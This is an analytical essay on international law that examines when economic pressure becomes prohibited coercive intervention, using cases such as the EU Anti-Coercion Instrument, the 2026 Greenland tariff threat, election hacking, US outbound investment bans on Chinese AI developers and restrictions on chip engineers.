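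The adopted text did not settle whether the EU may take countermeasures when a third country coerces only one member. Ordinarily, only an injured state may take them, but if China coerces Lithuania, countermeasures by the EU would have all 27 members breaking obligations to China. According to Recital 10, coercing one member affects the internal market and the EU as a whole. Jackson and Paddeu (2025) reply in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’* that an economic effect on the EU is not the same as a legal injury to it. They consider four possible justifications, including that the other members act on the victim's behalf or in the general interest, and find none entirely convincing. The problem does not arise if the EU uses only retorsion.

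### The tariff threat over Greenland

On January 17, 2026, President Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from eight European countries because they opposed American control of Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Associated Press' *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff* (2026) reports that the tariff would start in February and rise to 25 percent on June 1 unless a deal was reached for "the Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". Despite the headline, only six of the eight belong to the EU: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Norway and the United Kingdom are not members, so the Regulation does not protect them, although Article 7 provides for cooperation with other countries under the same pressure.

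The threat fits Article 2(1) closely. A tariff affects trade, and Trump named the act he wanted. Denmark had no obligation to sell territory, and few decisions belong more clearly to a state. The other five EU members had opposed American control and sent troops or other representatives to the island, and the definition also covers pressure to reverse either choice.

Most of the five factors also point toward coercion. The tariff would have covered goods from several of Europe's largest economies and more than doubled within four months. Bloomberg's *Trump Drops Tariff Threat After 'Framework' Greenland Deal* (2026) reported that Trump had "repeatedly attempted to coerce Europe over Greenland", which suggests a pattern. Washington might have cited Arctic security as a legitimate concern, but a 1951 agreement with Denmark already let it station as many troops on the island as it wanted, according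 to *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats* (Parrock, 2026). The threat's credibility is more debatable, since Trump abandoned it within four days, but its specific rate and starting date were good reasons to take it seriously when he made it.

The result under customary law is less certain. The narrowest threshold for coercion excludes economic measures, so a tariff threat would not qualify. The threat could qualify under the threshold that requires a wrongful act, because a special tariff on eight countries would probably break the GATT's rule on equal treatment unless the security exception applied. It would also have a good chance of qualifying under a severity threshold, though a 10 percent tariff is far milder than the embargo that the International Court of Justice did not regard as intervention in 1986.

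The EU prepared two responses, a €93 billion package of retaliatory tariffs and the Anti-Coercion Instrument. French President Macron wanted to activate the instrument, while German Chancellor Merz was more hesitant and wanted to "avoid escalation". They did not have to settle this disagreement because Trump dropped the tariffs on January 21 after meeting NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte, citing a "framework of a future deal" whose terms he did not disclose. He also ruled out taking Greenland by force, according to Euronews' *Trump suspends European tariffs after framework Greenland deal agreed* (2026). EU leaders met the next day, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the countermeasures "stayed on the table".

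The EU could hardly have used the instrument to respond by February 1, because the examination alone may take four months. But it could have started the procedure, and it could still have declared the threat coercive after Trump withdrew it. It did neither, so the case produced no official European finding on where lawful retorsion ends and prohibited coercive intervention begins.

### Why the EU has not used the instrument

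As of early December 2026, the EU had never used the instrument. In October, the Chinese-language article *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (2026) reported that the instrument had gone unused since late 2023. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real question was whether member states could agree to use it.

The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* blames the vote in the Council, because governments that fear eventual retaliation can block a finding of coercion even though the finding does not itself penalise the foreign country. The paper counts 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven members, and twelve members do not appear in the count. Those under pressure therefore always needed votes from governments with little at stake. The paper proposes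 that the Commission alone make the finding, while member states keep control of the response. This would probably produce more findings, though each would be weaker evidence of what the governments themselves believe.

### The Regulation as evidence of custom

The Regulation is binding EU law, and in its preamble the Council and the European Parliament stated that some economic coercion violates customary international law. They also claimed a right to take countermeasures against it. Some lawyers had inferred that Western governments regarded economic pressure as lawful, because those governments opposed UN resolutions against unilateral sanctions for decades. The Regulation makes that inference harder to defend, and an EU member would now find it hard to argue that trade restrictions are never intervention.

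Explicit statements like this are especially useful because sanctions practice is ambiguous. *Third-Party Countermeasures* argues that lawyers must show that sanctioning states believe they are acting legally, rather than infer *opinio juris* from what those states do. The article concerns countermeasures by states that were not injured, but the same caution applies to claims about coercion.

The Regulation supports the view that international law bans some severe economic coercion, but it does not show how severe the coercion must be. The Council could pass it by qualified majority, so its adoption does not establish what every member government believes. The EU was also writing about pressure on itself, which is the easiest kind to condemn. The EU has never applied the law, so its threshold is untested in practice. Leiden Law Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* reads the draft's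 criteria as covering only grave cases, partly because the 1986 judgment suggests that economic coercion does not easily break international law.

### The 2023 joint declaration

On June 9, 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a Joint Declaration Against Trade-Related Economic Coercion. It opposes trade and investment measures that governments use "in an abusive, arbitrary, or pretextual manner" to pressure another government or interfere with its "legitimate sovereign rights or choices". It adds that governments often disguise such measures as ordinary regulation, as China allegedly did with Lithuanian beef.

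The EU defines coercion by the purpose of the pressure, while the declaration also requires improper means. The declaration contrasts coercion with measures that governments adopt openly, in good faith and for a legitimate public purpose, and it lists "national security measures and sanctions" among them. *The United States Seeks to Counter China’s “Economic Coercion”* attributes the declaration's narrower wording to American interests, since the United States often uses economic measures while the EU is more often their target.

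The signatories expressed concern about coercion and promised to cooperate against it, but they avoided calling it illegal. The declaration is therefore much weaker evidence of *opinio juris* than the Regulation, though it shows that disapproval extends beyond Europe. It is also awkward for the United States, which signed it alongside the United Kingdom, one of the allies it later threatened with tariffs over Greenland. Those tariffs were neither secret nor disguised, but a threat to tax an ally's goods until it sells territory is hard to describe as anything but abusive.

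### The EU's own sanctions

Critics accuse these governments of condemning what they do themselves. After G7 leaders criticised economic coercion in May 2023, China's foreign ministry called the United States "the real coercer" and urged the G7 not to become an accomplice. The charge has some merit against the EU too. Lonardo and Szép find that the EU increasingly uses sanctions for foreign and security policy, and its trade bans on Russia are plainly meant to change Russia's behaviour.

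Recital 15 of the Regulation calls coercion wrongful only if the coercing state wants something the target is not obliged to do. By this test, which follows the same reasoning as Milanovic's, sanctions against Russia's war in Ukraine are not wrongful coercion. The EU must also consider whether a foreign government is pursuing an internationally recognised concern, such as peace and security, human rights, the environment or climate change. If the EU judged its own conduct the same way, most of its sanctions would have a respectable defence.

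The answer is convincing for sanctions against aggression or torture, but less so for pressure over policies that international law leaves open. Suppose a large economy restricted trade with a poor country until it adopted a climate target that no treaty required. The aim would be on the EU's list of legitimate concerns, but the poor country would still be free to reject the target. The Regulation does not specify which consideration should prevail. The United States could use the same list to defend its embargo on Cuba as a human rights policy, although the EU objects to that embargo's effects on foreign companies.

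## Election interference and coercion without a demand

Suppose one state hacks the computers that count another state's votes and changes the result. It makes no demand or threat, and if the operation goes well, nobody in the target country finds out. Governments that have spoken about election hacking agree that at least some of it is prohibited intervention. The United States has held since 2016 that manipulating another country's results would be a "clear violation" of the rule against intervention. The extortion model fits the measures against Qatar, but it cannot explain why hacking without a demand is prohibited.

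### How the control model works

Extortion works by making a government worse off if it refuses a demand. Changing a vote count bypasses the government's leaders, who receive no demand and so cannot avoid the harm by complying.

Milanovic therefore proposes the control model, under which a state coerces another if it materially deprives the other of the ability to control a matter in its reserved domain. In one of his everyday comparisons, an official seizes money from someone's bank account. This is coercion even if the official demands nothing, and regardless of the owner's opinion. The idea is much older than computers. *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, describes coercive interference as "depriving the state intervened against of control" over the matter in question.

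Support for rebels is the best-established example of coercion without a demand. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids states to finance or arm rebels and does not mention a demand. When the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that funding the contras was intervention, it did not require a demand either. A government that faces a foreign-funded rebellion loses some of its control over its own territory, whatever the foreign state wants.

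Milanovic's other old example is premature recognition, when a state recognises a breakaway region as independent before the region meets the legal criteria for statehood. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht called this "an act of intervention". It fits the control model less well, because recognition somewhat weakens the parent state's claim to the territory but does not by itself remove its officials or soldiers, so the state loses little practical control.

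The two models also differ in which element must concern the state's reserved domain. In extortion, only the demand must concern it, and the harm can be to anything, as with the flight bans on Qatar. The control model involves no demand, so the act itself must take away the state's control over a reserved matter.

### What governments have said

Most official definitions of coercion come from statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) collects. The wording below comes from CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, with two exceptions. New Zealand's comes from its government's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), and the United Kingdom's comes from a speech by its Attorney General, Suella Braverman (Braverman (2022), in *International Law in Future Frontiers*).

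| Government | Year | What makes interference coercive |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | "compelling a state to take a course of action" it would not voluntarily pursue |
| Australia | 2020 | means that "effectively deprive the State of the ability to control" sovereign matters |
| New Zealand | 2020, updated 2025 | "an intention to deprive the target state of control" |
| Germany | 2021 | the target's "will is manifestly bent" |
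| United Kingdom | 2022 | "depriving a State of its freedom of control" |
| Canada | 2022 | effects that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" |
| Denmark | 2023 | an effort "designed to have a decisive impact on outcomes or conduct" |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | an activity "intended to deprive" the state of its ability to exercise control |

Some of these governments define coercion as compelling a state to act, others as taking away its control, and Canada accepts either. This division differs slightly from Milanovic's, because a state can compel another without demanding anything. If hackers change the outcome of a vote count, they make the country install a candidate who lost. In the US Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (2023), Caroline Krass used manipulated election results as an example of compulsion. Denmark also speaks of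 compelling the target, and it gives altered electronic ballots as an example of intervention.

The control definition is needed for disruption that forces no particular decision on anyone. A state that uses malware to shut down hospitals for a week may intend nothing beyond the damage. Braverman wanted the rule to cover such cases even where nobody can identify a specific act the target had to take or give up. Her examples include operations that disrupt ambulance dispatch, stop a national energy supply chain, or interfere with taxation and lending.

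Austria's 2024 statement is harder to classify. It describes manipulating election results as a possible intervention "if undertaken to compel a state to involuntarily change a government policy", which seems to exclude tampering with no policy aim. But its example of a clear violation is a disinformation campaign that brings down a government, and the example mentions neither a demand nor a policy the attacker wants changed.

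Britain has a particular reason to favour a broad definition of coercion. It denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, so it may have no legal complaint against an operation that is neither force nor intervention. Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of cyber law, suspects that this gap explains much of the push to widen the definition. In the Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023), he argues that lawyers should not stretch the rule on intervention to make up for a mistake about sovereignty. His suspicion may be right about Britain, but New Zealand and the Czech Republic accept that sovereignty is a separate rule and still define coercion by loss of control.

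A few governments have gone beyond hacking and mentioned economic pressure:

- Costa Rica wrote in 2023 that coercion may occur when a state "exercises significant political or economic pressure" on another. It relied on the General Assembly's 1981 declaration, which many states opposed.
- The African Union's common position of 2024 extends the prohibition to economic instruments. It adds that coercion need not deprive a state completely of its freedom of choice.
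- Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reads the Friendly Relations Declaration as recognising coercion through economic pressure "aimed at compelling a State to alter its conduct".

These statements are evidence against the view that only force can coerce. None describes a mere refusal to sell as coercion, and Thailand's wording suggests pressure to change conduct, which is closer to extortion.

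Governments returned to the subject in July 2026, at the first plenary of a new UN forum on cyber security. The EU's delegate said that more than 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Much of that total comes from the joint texts of the African Union and the EU. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, put sovereignty and the prohibition of intervention first on a list of five areas that still needed discussion.

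China submitted a position paper to the same meeting, asserting each country's right to choose its own path in AI and its own AI products without being "coerced into taking sides" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). China is right that AI policy belongs to the reserved domain, at least where no treaty limits the choice. But a right to choose among products does not oblige anyone to sell them. The phrase "taking sides" better describes pressure on third countries, such as the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Huawei equipment out of their 5G networks.

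### Intent and knowledge

Intent is easy to show when a state makes a demand, but it becomes a serious question when there is none. Milanovic imagines a state that plants malware in another state's military network, intending only to hack the military, but the malware spreads to the election commission and disrupts a vote.

Under the New Zealand Government's test, this would not be intervention in the election, because the attacker did not intend to take away control over it. Germany also requires intent and warns that the rule would otherwise be "unduly broad". The Dutch, Canadian, Danish and Czech definitions all refer to a goal or design. Australia and Britain refer to depriving a state of control but do not say whether the deprivation must be deliberate. Costa Rica goes furthest in the other direction and considers it enough that a state "eventually causes coercive effects".

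Krass objected to a test based on loss of control alone because a state could fail it by disrupting another's affairs "even unwittingly". The main argument against requiring intent is that intent is hard to prove and easy to deny, so a careless attacker might owe nothing for a ruined election. New Zealand says intent may sometimes be inferred from the effects. An injured state can also complain of a breach of sovereignty, unless it shares Britain's view that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty. Requiring intent seems the better position, and most governments that have addressed the point support it.

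The intent requirement matters even more outside cyberspace. A large country that limits grain exports during a drought may wreck a neighbour's budget without intending to, and few people would call that intervention. Intent is easier to show when controls target a named rival, because governments usually announce what they hope to achieve. Milanovic separates intent from motive, so a state that deliberately takes away another's control still has the necessary intent even if its only motive is to protect its own security.

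Governments have said much less about whether the target must know what is happening. Milanovic found in 2023 that none of the states he surveyed had addressed the question, and the later Austrian, Czech and African Union statements on intervention do not address it either. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed, but most thought that knowledge was unnecessary. The majority has the better argument. A state that discovered a false vote count would annul the election, so the most damaging operations are the ones it never discovers. If knowledge were required, an operation would not count as intervention until the target discovered it.

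A foiled operation should probably count as prohibited intervention too. Milanovic compares it to paying officers to stage a coup that fails, which hardly anyone would excuse just because the government survived. The African Union and Costa Rica agree that an unsuccessful attempt can break the rule. Romania, however, requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target's affairs, which is hard to reconcile with treating failed attempts as violations.

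### Withholding help and taking away control

Technology denial often comes without a demand. A government that keeps advanced chips from a rival may want the rival to have fewer of them, whatever the rival offers in return. Such a denial does not fit the extortion model, so it is coercive only if it takes away the target's control over a reserved matter. But the denying state is usually withholding its own goods, money or services, which the target had no general right to receive.

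Milanovic raises this problem in discussing the American chip controls but does not resolve it. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, explains that the October 2022 rule could also cut off supplies from foreign manufacturers, because China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality and all high-end chips had some connection to the United States. The rule was meant to prevent China from using, making and developing such chips.

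It helps to separate three things a state might do:

- It can disable something the target already has, for instance by wiping the computers that run a power grid or remotely locking machines that a foreign customer has bought.
- It can end a supply on which the target depends, such as gas for heating or spare parts for hospital equipment.
- It can decline a new supply, such as a machine that the target has never had.

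Disabling fits the control model well. Switzerland's example of possible economic coercion, a cyber operation that paralyses a company important to the whole economy, is of this kind. Such an act will often break other rules as well. Declining a new supply hardly fits the model, because the target can still do everything it could do before the refusal and so loses no control, though it may fall behind its rivals over time.

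Ending a supply is the hard case. The best argument for calling it coercion is that it can have the same effect on the target as sabotage. A hospital loses power whether a foreign supplier closes the pipeline or foreign hackers crash the grid. Braverman counted the disruption of supply chains for essential medicines among the operations that could be unlawful, and if the rule protects a government's control over health care, the method of disruption alone should not decide whether it is lawful. The target's dependence is also not always its own fault, since the supplier may have encouraged it for years while the target let its alternatives decline. Cutting off that customer without warning then does it a harm that a country that had bought nothing could not suffer.

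The best argument against treating a supply cutoff as coercive intervention is that the target never controlled the supplier's gas, only its own hospitals and factories. A state's choice of what to export normally falls within its own reserved domain. Under the 1986 judgment, the supplier may stop trading unless a specific obligation requires it to continue. If dependence alone created a duty to keep supplying, the duty would grow as the customer bought more, and cautious governments would avoid selling to poor countries.

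Braverman's speech supports this side more than her examples suggest, because all of them were covert cyber operations and she listed economic sanctions among the acts of retorsion open to Britain. Schmitt adds that coercion must deprive a state of a choice, "and not just making a choice unappealing". A country that loses a supplier can usually ration, find another supplier or build its own industry, even if each option is painful.

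A supply cut-off can be distinguished more convincingly from hacking a hospital by what was already under the target's authority, which included the hospital's computers but not the supplier's future deliveries. It isn't enough to say that vote tampering takes away a decision while a cut-off takes away only the means to carry one out, because hacking a hospital also takes away only means, and several governments regard it as possible intervention.

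Under present law, the argument that a state is not coercing another by withholding its own goods is the stronger one. It weakens when the state also stops others from selling. A government that blocks a willing manufacturer in a third country is restricting more than its own products, although it may answer that the manufacturer relies on its technology. The argument is also weak where a supplier times a withdrawal to make existing systems fail. If a supplier ends essential software support for a power grid overnight in midwinter because it wants the grid to collapse, it has formally only stopped providing a service. But its conduct is very close to sabotage, and a tribunal that accepted the control model could reasonably treat it as sabotage.

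### Four questions for any measure

The law so far supplies no single test for where retorsion ends, but it does supply four questions:

1. Does the measure break an obligation owed to the target? If it does, it is not retorsion, and the state needs a treaty exception or a valid countermeasure to justify it. If it breaks no other rule, the target has to rely on the non-intervention rule alone.
2. Does it bear on the target's reserved domain? In an extortion case this depends on what the state demands. Under the control model it depends on what the measure itself takes away.
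3. Is there a demand? It can be unwritten, as the United States argued about China's restrictions on Lithuania. A supply cut that would be hard to call coercive under the control model may still be extortion if the supplier offers to resume deliveries in return for a change of policy.
4. How severe is the harm or the loss of control? The size of the measure matters, and so do the target's dependence and its access to other suppliers. Governments that use this criterion have not set a figure, so it is where two honest lawyers are most likely to disagree.

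## The US ban on investment in Chinese AI companies

Since January 2, 2025, the United States has barred its citizens and companies from making certain investments in Chinese AI developers. In October 2026, the Treasury Department proposed extending the ban to all developers of AI systems in China. The ban is easier to defend as retorsion than the other two kinds of measure tested here, because few treaties limit a government's control over its own investors and China never had a right to their money. But the proposal covers so much ordinary technology that China can plausibly say the purpose is to hold back its AI industry as a whole.

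### From the 2023 order to the 2026 proposal

President Biden started the program with an executive order on August 9, 2023. It named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern and covered three fields: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. According to the background section of US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order was aimed at both money and the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. In venture capital, these benefits usually include advice, contacts and help with hiring.

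The Treasury's rules under the order took effect in January 2025. On December 18 of that year, President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which gave the program its own statute. The Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules, until March 13, 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

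The Treasury proposed the broader ban on October 22, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 7. The current rules stay in force until the Treasury finishes the new ones, which would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### Whom the rules bind and what they ban

The rules bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. American companies must also keep the foreign companies they control from making banned investments. The rules cover purchases of shares in private companies, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, and some investments through foreign funds.

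The current rules ban some investments in Chinese AI companies and only require investors to report others, depending on what the company's AI system is for and how many computing operations were used to train it. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that Treasury's proposal would replace these tiers with a ban on investing in a company that develops any AI system.

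| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if mainly on biological sequence data) | Banned | Banned |
| AI intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Report | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report | Banned |
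| Any other AI | No restriction | Banned |

The proposal calls these "super intelligence systems", following a September 2026 order that renamed AI, but the systems need not be especially intelligent. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) interprets the term to include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models.

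Investors could still make some chip deals if they reported them. Even those deals would be banned if the target or an affiliate appeared on one of several government lists, including the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The Treasury also added biotechnology, and the ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds or biofuels.

Current exemptions from the rules include publicly traded shares, index funds, small passive stakes in investment funds, and purchases in which an American buys out all the Chinese owners. The COINS Act largely keeps these exemptions and lets the president waive the rules in the national interest, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). An American can therefore usually buy a Chinese AI developer's shares on a stock exchange, but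 under the proposal could not lead its funding round.

The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (ABC News, 2026). That is a low threshold for venture capital. It would not have exempted the $92,500 that a subsidiary of Amidi, an American company, invested in a Chinese AI and robotics company. Amidi failed to report the investment and received the program's first fine, which Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) puts at $200,000.

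### How much American money was involved

The best count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, or 17 percent of all such deals. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 percent of the money raised in all the deals. That figure includes money from other countries' investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller, by an amount that is not publicly known.

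Most of the decline seems to have come before the rules. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, put American venture capital deals in China across all industries at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden's order. China's crackdown on its own internet companies had already made investors nervous, and some probably expected American restrictions too.

In the roughly 21 months since the rules took effect, the US Treasury has received about 100 notifications for chips and AI together. This number is a poor measure of what the program prevented, because it leaves out banned deals that investors abandoned and counts transactions rather than dollars. But it suggests that the reportable part of the market was already small when the Treasury proposed to close off most of the remaining AI investment.

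### Treaties and the control of outgoing capital

The ban isn't retorsion if it breaks an obligation to China, so the first of the four questions is whether it violates a treaty. The United States and China have no investment treaty. They began negotiating one in 2008 but never finished. Even a typical investment treaty would help China little here, because it protects investors after they put money into the other country and does not oblige their own government to let them invest.

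WTO law also constrains the investment ban less than it constrains export controls. The GATT bars most restrictions on exports of goods, but capital is not a good. The WTO's agreement on services does require a member to let capital cross its border when the movement is an essential part of a service the member has promised to admit. A Chinese fund manager who sells stakes in a fund to Americans might try to use this provision if the United States had made a promise covering that service. The claim would be narrow, and the United States would invoke the agreement's security exception, which resembles the one in the GATT.

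Two other texts deal with capital directly. The Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund, to which both countries belong, expressly allow members to control international capital movements, but not in a way that restricts payments for current transactions such as ordinary trade. Under the capital movements code of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, members promise to let their residents invest abroad. China hasn't joined the code, so the United States has made it no such promise, and the code also has an exception for essential security interests.

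China is left with general international law, where the 1986 Nicaragua judgment weakens its case because it left states free to end aid and trade unless they had committed themselves to continue. The embargo on Nicaragua restrained willing American traders just as the investment ban restrains willing investors, and governments have regulated what their nationals do abroad for as long as there have been embargoes. These precedents weigh against the objection that the government is blocking a venture fund's money rather than withholding its own.

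The ban also differs from the American sanctions on Cuba in that a Japanese fund with no American owners or managers may invest in a Chinese AI company without penalty under these rules. One harder case is an American executive at a foreign company. Under the current rules, the executive may not direct a deal that would be banned for an American. Rhodium Group notes that the proposal would also require the executive to report any notifiable deal he or she knowingly directs. Still, the duty would fall on the American and not on the foreign employer, so it would rest on ordinary jurisdiction over nationals.

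### Pressure without a demand

China's choice to develop AI, including military AI, lies mostly within its reserved domain. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), Congress wanted to stop American investment from benefiting adversaries' "military modernization efforts, surveillance states, and human rights abuses". Human rights abuses fall outside the reserved domain, but China is free to modernise its army within the limits of its treaties. The ban's purpose therefore partly concerns matters China is entitled to decide for itself, and its lawfulness depends on whether it is coercive.

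The extortion model doesn't fit, because the United States has not offered to lift the ban if China changes a policy. It could easily do so later, for example by trading the president's waiver for rare earths. Threatening to keep the ban until China gave way on an unrelated matter would look much more like extortion. So far, the evidence suggests that the United States is not using the ban as leverage. One administration created the program and another is expanding it, and Rhodium Group reads the proposal as a sign that technology competition sets hard limits on Trump's willingness to make deals.

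Under the control model, whether the ban is coercive depends on what it takes away. China keeps its laboratories, engineers and computers, and Chinese companies may keep the American money they already have, since the new rules would not be retroactive. The model hardly fits a start-up that has never had an American investor, because the ban only denies it a new source of money. A company that counted on an existing American backer for its next funding round has a stronger complaint, but it had no right to that money either.

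The harm also looks modest next to the cases already discussed. Chinese companies can raise money from domestic funds, their own government, investors in other countries and the stock market. Losing American advice and contacts may hurt them more than losing the cash, because other investors can replace the cash but may not have equally good contacts. That loss matters to a young company, but the pressure is far less than Qatar faced from a closed border and airspace. It is hard to see how a court that did not count the embargo on Nicaragua as intervention could count this ban.

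### The argument from breadth

The best argument against the ban starts from its breadth. The 2025 rules were meant to target systems that might help an army or a surveillance agency. Under the proposal, an American could not invest in a Chinese start-up that makes a warehouse robot or a translation program. When a government bans support for nearly everything an industry makes, a narrow security purpose becomes less convincing, and it is reasonable to infer that the government wants the industry itself to grow more slowly.

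That inference matters legally if Bowett was right that an improper purpose can make lawful economic pressure coercive, since slowing a rival's civilian economy is plausibly such a purpose. China could add that American investors were willing to fund its companies, and that the ban also applies to companies in third countries. It could also point to the prospect of US allies adopting similar restrictions. The COINS Act encourages American officials to help partners develop similar programs, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press them to do so through trade deals. If enough rich countries joined, Chinese companies would lose the alternatives to American investment that make the present ban easy to bear.

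Defenders of the ban can reply that AI is a general-purpose technology. The software that steers a warehouse robot may also steer a military one, so a rule limited to declared military uses would be easy to evade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aim was "to prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Taken literally, the aim is to keep American money out of Chinese technology, which is narrower than stopping China from developing it.

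The reply about dual use is only partly convincing, since it would justify a ban on investing in almost any modern industry. The distinction in Bessent's sentence is more important. Even if the United States hopes that Chinese AI will fall behind, it is only withholding help. The non-intervention rule requires coercion, and a bad motive does not make that refusal coercive. A lawful refusal could still be coercive under Milanovic's severity threshold, but the ban alone is unlikely to be severe enough. If the United States threatened an ally with tariffs unless it adopted the same ban, the ally could complain of interference with its own investment policy, and its claim would be stronger than China's. The ban may also be judged differently as part of a larger package of measures.

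### China's objections and its own controls

China's foreign ministry called Biden's 2023 order economic coercion and technological bullying, and said its real aim was to deprive China of its right to develop. The commerce ministry objected that the order departed from the principles of the market economy and fair competition. These are serious policy complaints, but market principles are not obligations the United States owes China. The right to development has a firmer source in a 1986 General Assembly declaration, but the United States cast the only vote against it, and the declaration does not require any state to let its citizens invest in a particular country.

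China's own conduct makes the objection harder to sustain. China has controlled outgoing capital for decades, and Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* describes a new regulation with a broad national security review and penalties that can apply to individuals. China also generally bars foreign investors from owning more than half of a company in many kinds of online services, and since 2021 it has required a security review before they take control of companies in important information technology and other key fields.

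Both governments' controls were at issue in the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent and moved from China to Singapore in 2025. The American venture firm Benchmark had invested in it, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment once Manus was a Singaporean company. The proposed rule would make such a review easier to justify. It would cover a company anywhere if a Chinese person or body can direct its management, and would take into account where a company does most of its business, not just where it is formally headquartered.

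Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry announced a review the next month, and in April 2026 the country's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Beijing worried that a company built by Chinese engineers would come under American ownership. Washington had nearly the opposite concern, that American money would build up a Chinese company, and its rules exempt a purchase that removes all the Chinese owners.

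China has a reasonable claim to regulate technology that its residents developed on its territory, but ordering a Singaporean company and an American one to cancel a sale extends a state's authority further than forbidding its own citizens to invest. If China may lawfully order the cancellation to keep American capital out of Manus, it can hardly argue that the United States commits intervention by restricting American investment in similar companies.

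## Restrictions on AI researchers and engineers

Governments restrict researchers and engineers in three ways. A state can bar its own people from working for a rival, as the United States has done with China's chip industry. It can refuse entry to a rival's people, as the United States has done with some Chinese students. It can also stop its own people from leaving, as China has done to keep AI specialists at home. None of these restrictions looks much like prohibited intervention, but exit controls may violate the engineers' own rights.

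### Americans who work on Chinese chips

Most export controls restrict goods and technology, but in October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one that restricts what people can do. If a Chinese factory making advanced chips bought a foreign machine that American export law did not cover, an American engineer needed a licence to deliver or repair it. The rule binds "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

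The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the rule on an older power to stop Americans from helping foreign weapons programs. It formally notified Americans that work on advanced Chinese chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), one company or group objected that no ally had given its own citizens a similar notice. In the same document, BIS states its aims more broadly as restricting China's military modernisation and degrading its ability to violate human rights.

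The rule is narrower than a ban on employment. It covers people who authorise shipments, make deliveries or service equipment, and it excludes clerical work, published information and the results of fundamental research (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*). BIS normally presumes that it will refuse a licence.

BIS extended the rule to Macau in January 2023. That October, it extended the rule to companies from other arms-embargoed countries and exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. An American employed by a Dutch toolmaker can therefore service a Chinese factory without breaking this rule, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese employer.

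The version of the regulation in force in August 2026 did not extend the chip rule to AI development. An American could take a job training models at DeepSeek, subject to the ordinary controls on any technology they brought. But another part of the regulation forbids any "contract, service, or employment" that an American knows may help Chinese military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS warned that helping a Chinese company train an AI model could need a licence if the American knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

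China would struggle to argue that the rule is prohibited intervention. The United States never promised China the labour of American engineers, and a state has clear jurisdiction over its own nationals abroad. China's choice to make advanced chips belongs to its reserved domain, but the United States attached no demand to the rule. China could still argue loss of control. Its best point is that the rule covers maintenance, so a factory could lose the people who kept its existing machines running. This is the difficult case of ending a supply on which the target depends. But although the factory controlled its machines, it never controlled the Americans, who could have resigned at any time.

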